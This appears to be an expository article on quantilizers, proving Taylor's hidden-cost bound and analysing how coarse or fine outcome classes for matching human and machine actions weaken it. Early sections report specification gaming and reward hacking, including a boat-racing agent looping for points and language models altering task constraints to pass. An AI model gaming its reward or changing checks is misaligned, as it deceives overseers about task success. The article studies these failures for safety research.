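# How coarse or fine outcome-equivalence classes change what a human-imitating quantilizer may do

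## Quantilizers and the distribution of human actions

A quantilizer is a proposed AI agent that chooses at random among the better-scoring actions in a distribution of ordinary ones, whereas a conventional agent would take the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, introduced the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). The design lets a machine improve on a trusted source of behaviour while limiting how far it can stray from that source. The source is usually people, and the details of that choice matter a good deal because a machine rarely acts through the same controls as a person.

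### Why maximizing is risky

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an expected-utility maximizer takes the action whose outcomes have the highest number on average. This causes problems when the designers leave something out of the function. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market, whose utility function doesn't account for whether its trades cause a crash. If the most profitable strategy would crash the market, a maximizer will carry it out.

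Milder versions of this have already happened. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. In one, a program that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same boost, because this scored more than finishing the race. In another, simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Language models also exploit flaws in the scoring of their tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models with access to tools do this, and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models tried to change the constraints of a task to pass it, especially on the harder variants.

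A small omission from a reward function can do large damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several features of the world and a machine whose reward function includes only some of them, with limited resources. It gives conditions under which endlessly optimizing this incomplete reward drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The result is plausible because resources the machine uses for the rewarded features are unavailable for the others.

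*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, discusses this under Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In extremal Goodhart, one form of the law, the score correlates with the real goal across the usual range of actions but not at the extreme, and often there is no warning of this while optimization is weak. Typical actions are therefore mostly fine, and the danger is in optimizing so hard that the chosen action is no longer typical. A quantilizer is an attempt to define precisely how to optimize without going that far.

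### The definition

Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution, which the quantilizer starts from, and let $U(a)$ be the action's expected utility. For a chosen number $q$ between 0 and 1, the quantilizer ranks the actions from highest to lowest $U$ and keeps actions from the top until their base probabilities add up to $q$. It then draws one of the kept actions in proportion to base probability. Because the kept actions have total probability $q$, each is drawn with probability $p(a)/q$.

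The cut will usually fall in the middle of some action, which then keeps only the part of its probability that lies above the cut. If $P(a)$ stands for the total base probability of the actions ranked above $a$, the quantilizer takes action $a$ with probability

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases} p(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ lies wholly above the cut},\\ (q-P(a))/q & \text{if the cut falls within } a,\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ lies below the cut.}\end{cases}$$

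Actions with equal utility may go in any order.

Suppose an office has to fill a lecture hall, and utility is the expected number of sign-ups. There are five possible actions, and the second column of the table gives an invented share of office workers who would take each one.

| Action | Base probability $p$ | Sign-ups $U$ | $Q$ at $q=0.5$ | $Q$ at $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a bought list of addresses, claiming falsely that seats are almost gone | 0.02 | 90 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
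| Email last year's audience personally | 0.18 | 60 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Send one notice to the members' list | 0.40 | 40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Put up posters | 0.30 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $q=0.1$ the quantilizer keeps the best-scoring tenth of what people do. The false claim makes up 0.02 of that 0.1 probability and the personal emails make up the other 0.08, so dividing by 0.1 gives them chances of 0.2 and 0.8. The quantilizer averages 66 sign-ups, compared with 33.1 for the office worker and 90 for a maximizer, which always makes the false claim. At $q=0.5$ the quantilizer averages 49.2.

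### The bound on hidden cost

None of those numbers include the people who feel cheated. Call harm that the utility function does not measure the hidden cost, and write it $c(a)$, with $c(a)\ge 0$ for every action. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The proof takes two lines:

$$Q(a)\le \frac{p(a)}{q}\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

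$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

The first line follows from the definition. An action above the cut has probability $p(a)/q$, an action at the cut has part of that, and the rest have zero. The second line multiplies both sides by the cost and sums over actions, which preserves the inequality because no cost is negative. So a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times.

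The proof does not depend on the value of $c$ for any particular action. This is the main attraction of the result, because a designer who could write down the hidden cost would put it into the utility function. In the lecture example, if the false claim does 100 units of harm and the other actions none, the office worker's expected cost is 2 and the 0.1-quantilizer's is 20, exactly at the limit. If instead each personal email does 10 units of harm as an intrusion, the expected cost rises from 1.8 for the worker to 8 for the quantilizer, a factor of about 4.4. If the harm comes from the notice to the members' list instead, the quantilizer at $q=0.1$ does none. The same bound holds in all these cases, so the designer does not have to know which of them is real.

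The designer does need some confidence about the average error. *Embedded Agency* sets the fraction $q$ by dividing the expected error under the trusted distribution by the expected error the designer will accept. If office workers cause 2 units of harm on average and the office can tolerate 20, then $q$ can be 0.1. *Embedded Agency* also notes that this is awkward in practice, because it is unclear how to estimate the average error or choose an acceptable level, and because lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden.

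Taylor showed that no rule can get more utility than a quantilizer while keeping the same limit on harm. If a rule gives some action a probability above $p(a)/q$, it breaks the limit when all the hidden cost falls on that action. A rule that respects the limit for every cost function must therefore keep each action's probability at or below $p(a)/q$. A quantilizer gets the most utility within these bounds because it gives the best actions their maximum probability first.

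Quantilizers limit the probability of each action separately. The method now common in training language models instead penalizes the model for its KL divergence from a base model (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the two approaches as closely related. A $q$-quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is never more than $\log(1/q)$, or about 2.3 at $q=0.1$. But a rule can keep its divergence below this limit and still break the quantilizer's ceiling on a single action. For example, a rule that raises one action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, and scales down the rest evenly, makes that action ten thousand times as likely with a divergence of only about 0.08.

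### The two ends of the scale, and the actions nobody takes

At $q=1$ the quantilizer discards nothing and imitates the base distribution. As $q$ goes to 0 it becomes a maximizer, but only over the support of the base distribution, meaning the actions with probability above zero. In the lecture example this happens as soon as $q$ falls to 0.02, when the false claim makes up all of the remaining share. The bound still holds there, but it allows up to fifty times the office worker's harm.

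An action with a base probability of zero stays at zero for every $q$, because zero divided by $q$ is zero. Carey insists on this because a strategy that puts any probability on an action the demonstrators never take has no limit on its possible loss. That action could be arbitrarily harmful without affecting the demonstrators' average harm. For the same reason, Carey warns against rules that always choose a single action from a continuum where each action has probability zero.

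Best-of-n sampling, a common technique with language models, has the same property. It draws $n$ answers from the model, scores them and returns the best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that this never leaves the base model's support, and that its power to find a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under the base model and on the number of draws. An answer $a$ can be returned only if it is among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability at most $n\,p(a)$. Taylor's argument therefore also applies to best-of-n, with $n$ in place of $1/q$.

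### When the guarantee fails

The step that multiplies by $c(a)$ requires non-negative costs, and Carey worked out what happens without that condition. Carey splits an action's real value into the explicit reward $U$ and an unseen part $I$, and assumes that the demonstrators' average of $I$ is at least $-k$. If $I$ is never positive, a quantilizer's real value is at least its expected $U$ minus $k/q$, the same as Taylor's bound. If unseen benefits are possible up to some cap $b$, the guarantee drops by a further $b(1-q)/q$, which is nine times the cap at $q=0.1$. Without a cap there is no guarantee, and only pure imitation is safe. In the lecture example, if posters do 10 units of unseen good for the neighbourhood and the false claim does 150 units of harm, the office worker's average is exactly zero. The 0.1-quantilizer has dropped the posters and kept the false claim, so its average is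 a loss of 30. Carey also treats the opposite case, in which losses have a floor and benefits have no cap. In that case, either plain maximizing or plain imitation gives a better guarantee than anything in between. MIRI adds repeated games to the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

### Why people, and which actions

Ten times a small harm may be tolerable, but ten times a catastrophe is not, so the bound is useful only if the starting distribution has a low average hidden harm. The designer needs a source of actions that meets this condition even though nobody can itemize the harms. People who do a job every day are the obvious candidate. Office workers already fill lecture halls, and the side effects have not been catastrophic. People also avoid many things that no designer would think to write down. MIRI's announcement mentions a system for curing cancer that could lower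 cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. That strategy would be bizarre for a human, so a quantilizer that starts from human actions is correspondingly unlikely to adopt it. Carey's condition on the demonstrators rests on a similar idea, that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstration.

Cohen and colleagues, who also use randomly sampled humans as their example of a trusted policy, say that the policy need only be trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes one is worried about. But that trust has to cover the rare person as well as the average one. An action that one person in a thousand would take can have a probability of one in ten under a 0.01-quantilizer, if the action scores well enough.

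The proof also assumes that the human and the agent choose from the same set of actions. This is easy to miss because the assumption is built into the notation, which uses the same $a$ when the proof compares $Q(a)$ with $p(a)$ and multiplies both by $c(a)$. In Carey's formal statement, the human demonstrations and the agent's strategy are two distributions over one set of actions. Cohen and colleagues likewise draw the trusted humans' actions and the agent's actions from a single alphabet. The assumption is natural enough in a video game, where the player and the program can send the same few commands to the same simulator.

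Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 human workers and several AI agents on the same 16 office tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing logos. People worked mostly through windows and menus, while the agents wrote programs for nearly everything (a program-use rate of 93.8%), even on visual tasks and when they could have used the mouse. Whether the agents worked the same way as people depends on how finely the steps are described. When described broadly, the human and agent procedures had 83.0% of their steps in common. At the next level of detail, the agents' alignment was 34.9% with people who used programs and 7.1% with people who did not.

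The second action in the lecture example is to email last year's audience personally. An office worker does this by opening a mail program, typing a message to each person and pressing send. A machine can pass the same texts directly to the mail server. If the list of actions consists of keystrokes and server calls, and no office worker ever calls a mail server by hand, then the machine's action has base probability zero and the quantilizer may never take it. If the list instead includes "email last year's audience personally", the machine's action has the full base probability of 0.18. Taylor's theorem does not determine which list to use, so it leaves open when a call to a mail server counts as the same action as a person typing.

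## What it means for a human action and a machine action to have the same outcome

The designer of a quantilizer therefore needs a rule for matching machine actions with human ones. This rule is part of specifying the base distribution, and MIRI warned in its announcement that quantilization depends strongly on that specification.

A machine may be unable to match a human action if matching means following the same procedure. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a Sudoku puzzle that a person and an AI can both solve, though the AI can't solve it the way the person would. If the AI learns to imitate how people fill in the grid, it will usually fail to solve the puzzle, and a quantilizer that starts from this imitation is unlikely to do better unless it optimizes very hard. Comparing the finished grids instead would let the AI use its own method.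 The designer then has to decide which results to compare, and how closely.

### Outcome records and outcome classes

Robotics researchers call the problem of matching behaviour between two different bodies the correspondence problem. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, give the example of a demonstrator who opens a container to get at the chocolate inside. A successful match might require the imitator to unwrap the paper without tearing it, or only to open the container somehow. They argue that the answer depends on the observer, and that no absolute threshold separates a successful match from a failed one.

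A quantilizer needs a threshold, because an action either has some base probability or has none. Let $H$ be the set of human actions and $M$ the set of machine actions. An outcome record is a function $r$ that gives every action in either set a description, drawn from one common list of possible descriptions. For emails, $r(a)$ might consist of the recipients, the text and the hour of arrival. Two actions belong to the same outcome class when their descriptions are identical:

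$$a\sim b\quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(a)=r(b).$$

Having the same outcome description is an equivalence relation. Every action is equivalent to itself. If $a$ is equivalent to $b$, then $b$ is equivalent to $a$. If $a$ is equivalent to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is equivalent to $c$. These properties hold because equality between descriptions has them. Every action therefore belongs to exactly one class, so adding up human probability across classes never counts any of it twice.

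Approximate matching isn't transitive. Suppose that two emails match if they arrive within five minutes of each other. An email at 10:00 then matches one at 10:04, which matches one at 10:08, but the emails at 10:00 and 10:08 don't match. Rounding every arrival time down to the hour makes matching transitive, but it puts emails at 10:59 and 11:01 in different classes.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn allow looser correspondences than this, in which an action can be paired with several others or with none. But they require that corresponding actions, begun from corresponding states, lead to corresponding states. Outcome records need a similar condition because the result of an action depends on the situation. The same call to a mail server can deliver a message one day and fail another. So the designer has to define the record for a given situation. If the result is still uncertain, the record can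 list the probabilities of the possible results.

### Coarser and finer records

A record $r$ is finer than a record $s$ if it can split the classes of $s$ but never merges them, so whenever $r(a)=r(b)$, also $s(a)=s(b)$. Equivalently, one can work out $s(a)$ from $r(a)$ alone, so $s(a)=f(r(a))$ for some function $f$. Deleting an item from a record or rounding a number in it makes it coarser. The coarsest record gives every action the same description and so puts them all in one class. The finest record describes each action so fully that no two share a class, so no machine action matches a human one.

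*Imitation With ALICE* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2002) describes a robot that learns to paint walls by watching people. It could copy the painter's brush strokes, or it could throw a bucket of paint at the wall, which might cover it just as evenly. If the record lists only the state of the wall, a successful throw is in the same class as an hour of careful brushing. If the record also lists the state of the carpet, the two are probably in different classes.

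ALICE is a system for imitation between different bodies, and its authors tested it on a chessboard, where the pieces are agents with different ways of moving and never capture each other. A Queen makes a series of moves, and another piece tries to reproduce it from the same starting square. Alissandrakis and colleagues distinguish three levels of comparison:

- At the end-point level, only the starting square and the final square count.
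- At the trajectory level, the imitator must also reach every square where the Queen stopped, in order.
- At the path level, it must also follow the squares that the Queen slid across between stops.

The end-point record is therefore the coarsest and the path record is the finest. A Queen that moves three squares east and then three squares back has the same end-point record as a piece that never moves, but a different trajectory record. A Rook can match a Queen's diagonal move at the trajectory level by moving along a row and then a column. It can't match the move at the path level because it crosses squares off the diagonal, but a King can, by following the diagonal one square at a time.

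Two records of an outcome can differ without either being finer than the other. The same group's later system, JABBERWOCKY, turns a person's movements into commands for simulated robots that rearrange objects on a table. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues point out in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms* that one can compare how far an object moved or where it ended up. The two comparisons agree if the robot's objects start where the person's did. But suppose the person moves a block from the 10 cm mark to the 20 cm mark, and the robot's block starts at 15 cm. The robot must move its block to 25 cm to match the distance, but to 20 cm to match the final position. A record that listed both distance and position would be finer than either, and no move by the robot would match the person's.

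### How human probability reaches the machine

Once the designer has chosen a record, three steps turn the distribution of human actions into a distribution of machine actions. Let $p(h)$ be the probability that a person takes action $h$.

First, add up the human probability in each class. The class with description $d$ receives

$$\bar p(d)=\sum_{h\in H:\;r(h)=d}p(h).$$

Second, discard the classes that contain no machine action. The probability that remains is the reachable share,

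$$\rho=\sum_{d\in r(M)}\bar p(d),$$

where $r(M)$ is the set of descriptions that the machine can bring about. Dividing each remaining class's probability by $\rho$ makes the total 1 again. If $\rho$ is zero, the method gives no base distribution.

Third, share out each class's probability among its machine members. The rule for doing this is the within-class rule. If $w(m)$ is the fraction that it gives to action $m$ within $m$'s own class, the machine's base distribution is

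$$p_M(m)=\frac{\bar p(r(m))}{\rho}\;w(m)$$

for each machine action whose class contains some human probability, and zero for the rest. The quantilizer then ranks the machine actions by utility and keeps the top fraction $q$ of $p_M$, exactly as before. (Discarding classes and rescaling also affects the limit on hidden cost, which has to be worked out again for the new distribution.)

In a small chessboard example, a Queen stands for the person and a Bishop for the machine. The Queen moves two squares north-east with probability 0.5, two squares east with probability 0.3, or three squares east with probability 0.2 (the probabilities are invented). The Bishop, which moves only diagonally, has four walks available: two squares north-east, three squares north-east, one square north-east and then one south-east, or one square south-east and then one north-east. The last two walks both end two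 squares east of the start.

The table gives the Bishop's base distribution under three records, from the finest to the coarsest. The within-class rule is an even split.

| Bishop's walk | Every square crossed | Landing square | Landing column only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two north-east | 1 | 0.625 | 0.267 |
| North-east, then south-east | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.267 |
| South-east, then north-east | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.267 |
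| Three north-east | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| *Reachable share* | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

If the record lists the landing square, each Queen move falls into its own class, and the class probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Bishop can't reach the square three to the east because that square has the opposite colour from the start, and a Bishop never changes colour. Discarding that class leaves a reachable share of 0.8, and dividing by it turns 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.625 and 0.375. The two-step walks share the 0.375 equally. If the record lists only the column, two of the Queen's moves fall into one class with probability 0.8, and three of the Bishop's walks share that class. The Bishop's long diagonal is now in the same class as the Queen's move three squares east, because both end three columns over.

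The ALICE experiments had similar steps but accepted near misses. For each demonstrated move, the system built a library of the imitator's own sequences that had the same effect and picked at random among the best it had found, which is a within-class rule. When no sequence had exactly the right effect, the piece moved as close as it could. For example, a Bishop imitating a move three squares east would stop on a square next to the target. The three-step transfer drops such a class, because a near miss may differ from the human outcome in a way that matters.

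The experimental results depended heavily on the imitator's body. Across 3,000 random Queen moves, compared at the trajectory level, the King and the Rook hit every target with a simple method that always stepped closer. The Knight hit fewer than a fifth of its targets with that method, because a Knight often has to move away from a square before it can land on it. After ALICE added useful sequences from the Knight's own history, the Knight hit nearly every target. ALICE didn't help the Bishop, which can't reach half of the board. For a quantilizer, failures like the Knight's would mean that the search had missed matching actions that exist, while failures like the Bishop's would limit the share of outcomes it could reach with any search.

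The Knight's few remaining errors came near the edge of the board, where some of its stored sequences no longer fitted. These errors disappeared on a 100-by-100 board. So the reachable share, like the outcome itself, depends on the situation.

### Coarser records match more actions

In the table, the number of walks with positive probability rises from one to three to four as the record gets coarser. A machine action is matched if its class contains something that people do with positive probability. In general, making the record coarser can add matched actions but can't remove any.

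To prove this, let $r$ be the finer record and $s$ the coarser one, so that $s(a)=f(r(a))$. Suppose that machine action $m$ is matched under $r$. Then there is a human action $h$ with $p(h)>0$ and $r(h)=r(m)$. Applying $f$ to both sides gives

$$s(h)=f(r(h))=f(r(m))=s(m),$$

so $h$ and $m$ also share a class under $s$, and $m$ is still matched. The same argument shows that the reachable share never falls, because a human action with a machine counterpart under $r$ keeps that counterpart under $s$.

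A machine action that matches a human action gets positive probability only if the rule for dividing probability within the class gives it some. An even split over a finite class always does. A rule that picks one fixed member of each class can reverse the effect of coarsening, because fewer classes then mean fewer available actions. If the record is so coarse that every action falls into one class, such a rule leaves the machine only one available action.

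### Why the chosen set need not grow

The quantilizer uses only the matched actions in the top fraction $q$. Suppose the Bishop's utility is its straight-line distance from the start. The long diagonal scores highest, at about 4.2, followed by the short diagonal at 2.8 and the two-step walks at 2.

With $q=0.2$, the quantilizer always takes the short diagonal under the record of every square crossed. This is the only walk that copies a Queen move square for square. The quantilizer also always takes it under the landing-square record, because it scores highest among the matched walks and its probability of 0.625 more than fills the top fifth. Under the column record, the quantilizer always takes the long diagonal instead, because that walk has a base probability of exactly 0.2 and fills the top fifth by itself.

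This happens because the total probability is always 1 and the quantilizer always keeps $q$ of it. A newly matched action with a high score uses some of that share and may push lower-scoring actions below the cutoff. Coarsening can therefore replace familiar behaviour with unfamiliar behaviour while the number of chosen actions stays the same. The number can also rise. At $q=0.5$, moving from landing squares to columns increases it from one to three, because the top half of the probability now covers both diagonals and part of a two-step walk. The number can fall if the utility function ranks the two-step walks just below the long diagonal. At $q=0.2$, the quantilizer would then keep both walks under the landing-square record, but still only the long diagonal under the column record.

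To predict the effect of a coarser record, a designer has to look at the scores as well as the matches. New matches that score below the old ones mostly add options the quantilizer won't use, though they can still change the probabilities of the other options.

### The same choice in current robots

Designers of robots that learn from video of people have to choose what the robot should match. *CosmoH2G* (2026) describes two common ways to imitate a person from a single demonstration. One converts the person's hand positions into gripper positions at every time step, which introduces errors because a hand and a gripper differ. The other follows the object's trajectory.

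In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) tried to keep both the outcome of a person's action and the motion that caused it. Their system divides a video of a household task into segments, each with a single change in the world, such as a drawer opening, and stores the change separately from the motion. The robot then tries grasps and motions close to the person's, prefers those it predicts to be safe, and continues until a vision-language model confirms the change. In the terms used here, the change is the outcome record, and the preference for safe, human-like motions is a within-class rule.

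When the robot executed the person's motion, translated to its own body, it never completed any of the seven tasks. With the full system, it completed each task in at least two of five attempts. In six of the seven tasks, it needed a different grasp from the person's. For example, to put a saucepan in a sink, it had to hold the pan from above because its arm would otherwise have hit the edge. Matching the change rather than the motion evidently helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate that factor, because the full system could also back up and try again, while direct execution could not.

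Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, set out four levels of imitation that resemble a series of increasingly coarse records. At the first level, the robot must reproduce the person's motion. At the second, it must reproduce only the final state of each object, at the third only the task in the ordinary sense, and at the fourth only the purpose. At the fourth level, a robot that has seen someone fill a cup from a teapot may have to use a water tap. After training on paired human and robot examples, four models averaged success rates of 42%, 42%, 39% and 29% on a real robot.

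This decline is consistent with the enlargement result because the robot's surroundings also change from level to level, and by the last level the original object is gone. In a fixed scene, a coarser standard can't be harder to meet. The numbers do show that matching by purpose permits actions that current robots often fail to find or carry out, so the set of matched actions a robot can actually use may be smaller than the set the standard allows.

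### The size of an action

The fineness of the record is separate from the size of the action unit, which is the amount of behaviour that counts as one action. For an office worker, the unit might be a keystroke, a message or a whole project. The record determines which facts about that unit the designer compares. A designer can combine a small unit with a coarse record by treating each keystroke as an action and comparing only the character that appears on the screen. It is also possible to treat a whole project as one action and record it down to the timing of every keystroke, which combines a large unit with a fine record.

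Read as a list of targets, ALICE's three levels change both the unit of action and the coarseness of the record. Alissandrakis and colleagues note that the end-point level has many Queen moves for each target, the trajectory level has one, and the path level has many targets for each move. One can therefore describe the trajectory level as a fine record of a whole walk or as a coarse record of a single move, which keeps only the landing square. The refinement order applies only to records of the same set of actions, so the designer has to choose the unit of action first.

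Different bodies can also need different numbers of actions for the same behaviour. A chess King may need three moves to get where a Queen gets in one, and a single server call may replace several hundred keystrokes. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn account for this by matching sequences of elementary actions rather than individual ones. SafeMimic's segments serve the same purpose, since each lasts as long as it takes to bring about one change.

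Video games involve many steps, so Carey had to choose what counts as one action when applying quantilizers to them. Carey treated a complete policy, or rule for playing the entire game, as a single action, with the reward for the whole episode as its utility. With a smaller unit, the quantilizer would have applied the cut more often. If a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ makes one draw for a whole task, no course of action becomes more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. If it makes ten draws, one for each step, every step can double in probability, and a particular sequence of ten can become $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely. This can happen even when the record is so fine that the machine can do only what people do.

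## How grouping actions by outcome changes the limit on harm

The transfer gives the machine its own base distribution, $p_M$. Taylor's theorem applies directly to $p_M$, so the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times that of $p_M$. But the designer trusted people's actions, and actions drawn from $p_M$ may do far more harm. A useful limit therefore has to compare the quantilizer with the people it imitates.

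### The bound after the transfer

Let $C=\sum_h p(h)\,c(h)$ be the expected hidden cost of what people do. In the outcome class with description $d$, let $c_H(d)$ be the average cost of the human actions, weighted by how often people take them. Let $c_M(d)$ be the average cost of the machine actions in the same class, weighted by the within-class rule:

$$c_H(d)=\frac{1}{\bar p(d)}\sum_{h:\,r(h)=d}p(h)\,c(h),\qquad c_M(d)=\sum_{m:\,r(m)=d}w(m)\,c(m).$$

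Suppose there is a number $k$ such that $c_M(d)\le k\,c_H(d)$ in every class that both people and the machine bring about. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_m Q(m)\,c(m)&\le\frac1q\sum_m p_M(m)\,c(m)\\
&=\frac{1}{q\rho}\sum_{d\in r(M)}\bar p(d)\,c_M(d)\\
&\le\frac{k}{q\rho}\sum_{d\in r(M)}\bar p(d)\,c_H(d)\\
&\le\frac{k}{q\rho}\,C.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is Taylor's theorem. The second substitutes the definition of $p_M$ and sums the cost over the classes, with a factor of $1/\rho$ because the transfer divided every class's probability by the reachable share $\rho$. The third uses the assumption about $k$. The last adds back the human actions that the machine can't match, which can't lower the sum because no cost is negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most $k/(q\rho)$ times the human level.

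The cap of $p_M(m)/q$ applies to each action separately, so the factor $1/q$ covers all selection by score, including selection among actions in the same class.

The chessboard example shows how $\rho$ enters. Under the landing-square record, the Bishop could reach 0.8 of the Queen's probability. If the move two squares north-east does one unit of harm and the others do none, the Queen's average cost is 0.5. The average under the Bishop's base distribution is 0.625, or $1/0.8$ times as much, because a harmless move has dropped out and the harmful one has taken over part of its share. If the utility function ranks the harmful move first and $q=0.625$, the quantilizer always makes it. The cost is then 1, which is exactly $0.5/(0.625\times0.8)$, so the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. (With a reachable share near zero, the limit is too high to be of any use.)

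Research on learning from recorded data uses a similar ratio. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a coefficient for grouped states that compares how often a policy visits each group with how often that group appears in the data. It makes an allowance for groups the policy almost never visits, since they hardly affect an estimate of the policy's performance. A limit on hidden harm can't make the same allowance, because a very rare class may contain a catastrophe.

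The designer chooses $q$, and can work out $\rho$ from data about people and from what the machine can do. But $k$ depends on the unknown hidden cost, so the designer also needs some confidence that the machine's way of producing an outcome isn't much worse than the human way.

If every action in a class has the same cost, whether a human or the machine takes it, both averages equal that cost and $k=1$, whatever rule chooses among the actions. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly divide outcomes into cells and assume that the reward is constant within each. They say this is unlikely ever to hold exactly, but offer it as an approximation to a world where similar outcomes have similar rewards.

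Recording outcomes in more detail makes it safer to assume that actions with the same outcome do equal harm. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, the outcome is everything a coding agent later observes, including prompts, data and logs, and describing one outcome might take terabytes. If harm depends only on those observations, actions with identical records do equal harm. But hardly any human action would then match a machine action, so the designer has to shorten the record and accept some variation in harm among actions grouped together.

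When that variation is small, it is easier to work with a difference than a ratio. If the machine's average cost exceeds the human average by at most $\delta$ in every class, the same steps give

$$\sum_m Q(m)\,c(m)\le\frac{C}{q\rho}+\frac{\delta}{q}.$$

The second term has no $\rho$ because the probabilities of the reachable classes add up to $\rho$, which cancels. At $q=0.1$, a difference of half a unit adds at most five units. This version also works for classes where people do no harm, whereas $k$ would be infinite if the machine did any harm there.

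### A day's mailing

Suppose an office treats a whole day's mailing as one action, since treating it as many separate emails raises further problems. People send 1 email with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1, while the machine can send any number from 1 to 10,000. Utility rises with the number sent. Each email has a hidden cost of one unit, perhaps its recipient's wasted time. People send 2.9 emails on average, so at $q=0.1$ the original bound on expected hidden cost is 29.

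The table compares three records. The within-class rule is an even split, and the reachable share is 1 throughout.

| Outcome classes | $k$ | Limit on expected cost | Quantilizer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each exact count | 1 | 29 | 20 |
| 1–9, 10–99 and higher bands | 5 | 145 | 54.5 |
| 1–10,000 together | about 1,724 | 50,005 | 9,500.5 |

When mailings are grouped by exact count, only the classes for 1 and 20 have nonzero probability under the human distribution. Mailings of 20 make up the top tenth, so the quantilizer always sends 20, which is 6.9 times the human average and within the original bound.

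With bands, the band 1–9 has probability 0.9, because people send 1 email that often, and the band 10–99 has probability 0.1, from the mailings of 20. Higher bands have probability 0 because people never send that many. The machine averages 5 emails in the lower band, where people average 1, and 54.5 in the upper band, where people average 20. The ratios are 5 and about 2.7, so $k$ must be at least 5. The upper band makes up exactly the top tenth, so the quantilizer draws evenly from 10 to 99. Its average of 54.5 is about 19 times the overall human average of 2.9, even though $q$ is still 0.1.

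The limit of 145 is rather loose because it is based on the worst class. For the proof, the inequality only has to hold for the sum over classes. Here the machine's base distribution averages 9.95 emails, 3.43 times the human average, which lowers the limit to 99.5.

With a single class, the machine's base distribution is uniform from 1 to 10,000 emails a day, and its average of 5,000.5 is about 1,724 times the human average. The quantilizer draws from the top tenth of this range, 9,001 to 10,000. Raising $q$ to make the quantilizer more cautious hardly helps, because even at $q=1$, where a quantilizer is supposed to imitate people, the machine averages about 5,000 emails a day.

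The even split causes this result as much as the coarse record does. If the within-class rule always took the smallest count, the quantilizer would send 10 emails under the bands and 1 under the single class. If the rule copied the proportions in which people send each number, it would send 20 under every record. But the designer needs to know the exact counts to copy those proportions, so using this rule amounts to using the finest record.

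### Quantilizing over classes and taking the best member

A designer who thinks of a class's members as interchangeable may use a different procedure, which scores each class by its best member, quantilizes over the classes, and has the machine take the highest-scoring action in the chosen class. If the members are equivalent, choosing the best one seems harmless.

Write $m^*(d)$ for the highest-scoring machine action in class $d$. The quantilizer chooses the class with probability at most $\bar p(d)/(q\rho)$, so

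$$\text{expected cost}\;\le\;\frac{1}{q\rho}\sum_{d\in r(M)}\bar p(d)\,c\big(m^*(d)\big).$$

If cost is constant within each class, $c(m^*(d))$ equals the human average and the limit is $C/(q\rho)$, as before. Otherwise, we can infer little about the cost of $m^*(d)$ from the class's average cost. Under an even split over $N$ members, all of the class's cost could fall on $m^*(d)$, making its cost $N$ times the machine average. As classes grow, this exceeds any fixed limit. If the within-class rule gives the best member no weight, the average doesn't constrain its cost even in a small class. Carey warned about this situation, in which a strategy uses an action with a base probability of zero.

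For example, suppose a class contains 10,000 wordings of the same email. One of them deceives its readers, does 1,000 units of harm and scores highest. The others each do one unit of harm, as does the human email. The machine's average harm is 1.1 units, so $k$ is only 1.1. Quantilizing over the wordings at $q=0.1$ keeps 1,000 of them and picks the deceptive one with probability 0.001. The expected harm is about 2 units, and the limit is 11. Quantilizing over classes and taking the best member uses the deceptive wording every time, which does 1,000 units of harm.

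In the mailing example the difference is smaller, because the even split already causes most of the harm. Taking the best member raises the average from 54.5 to 99 under the bands, and from 9,500.5 to 10,000 under the single class. But with a single class, $q$ has no effect because there is only one class to choose, so the machine sends 10,000 emails even at $q=1$.

MIRI discusses a related objection, that an agent that settles for good enough results might build a maximizer to get them. Quantilizers can avoid this if handing the task to a maximizer would be very unlikely under the base distribution. Taking the best member of each class removes that protection, because the designer has built in a maximizer that runs after the quantilizer makes its draw.

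The designer could still quantilize over classes and restore the limit $k/(q\rho)$ by ranking classes by their average utility, drawing one from the top fraction $q$, and then drawing a member by the within-class rule. No machine action would then have a probability above $p_M(m)/q$. This method would lose some utility, because the machine would often use a mediocre member of a good class.

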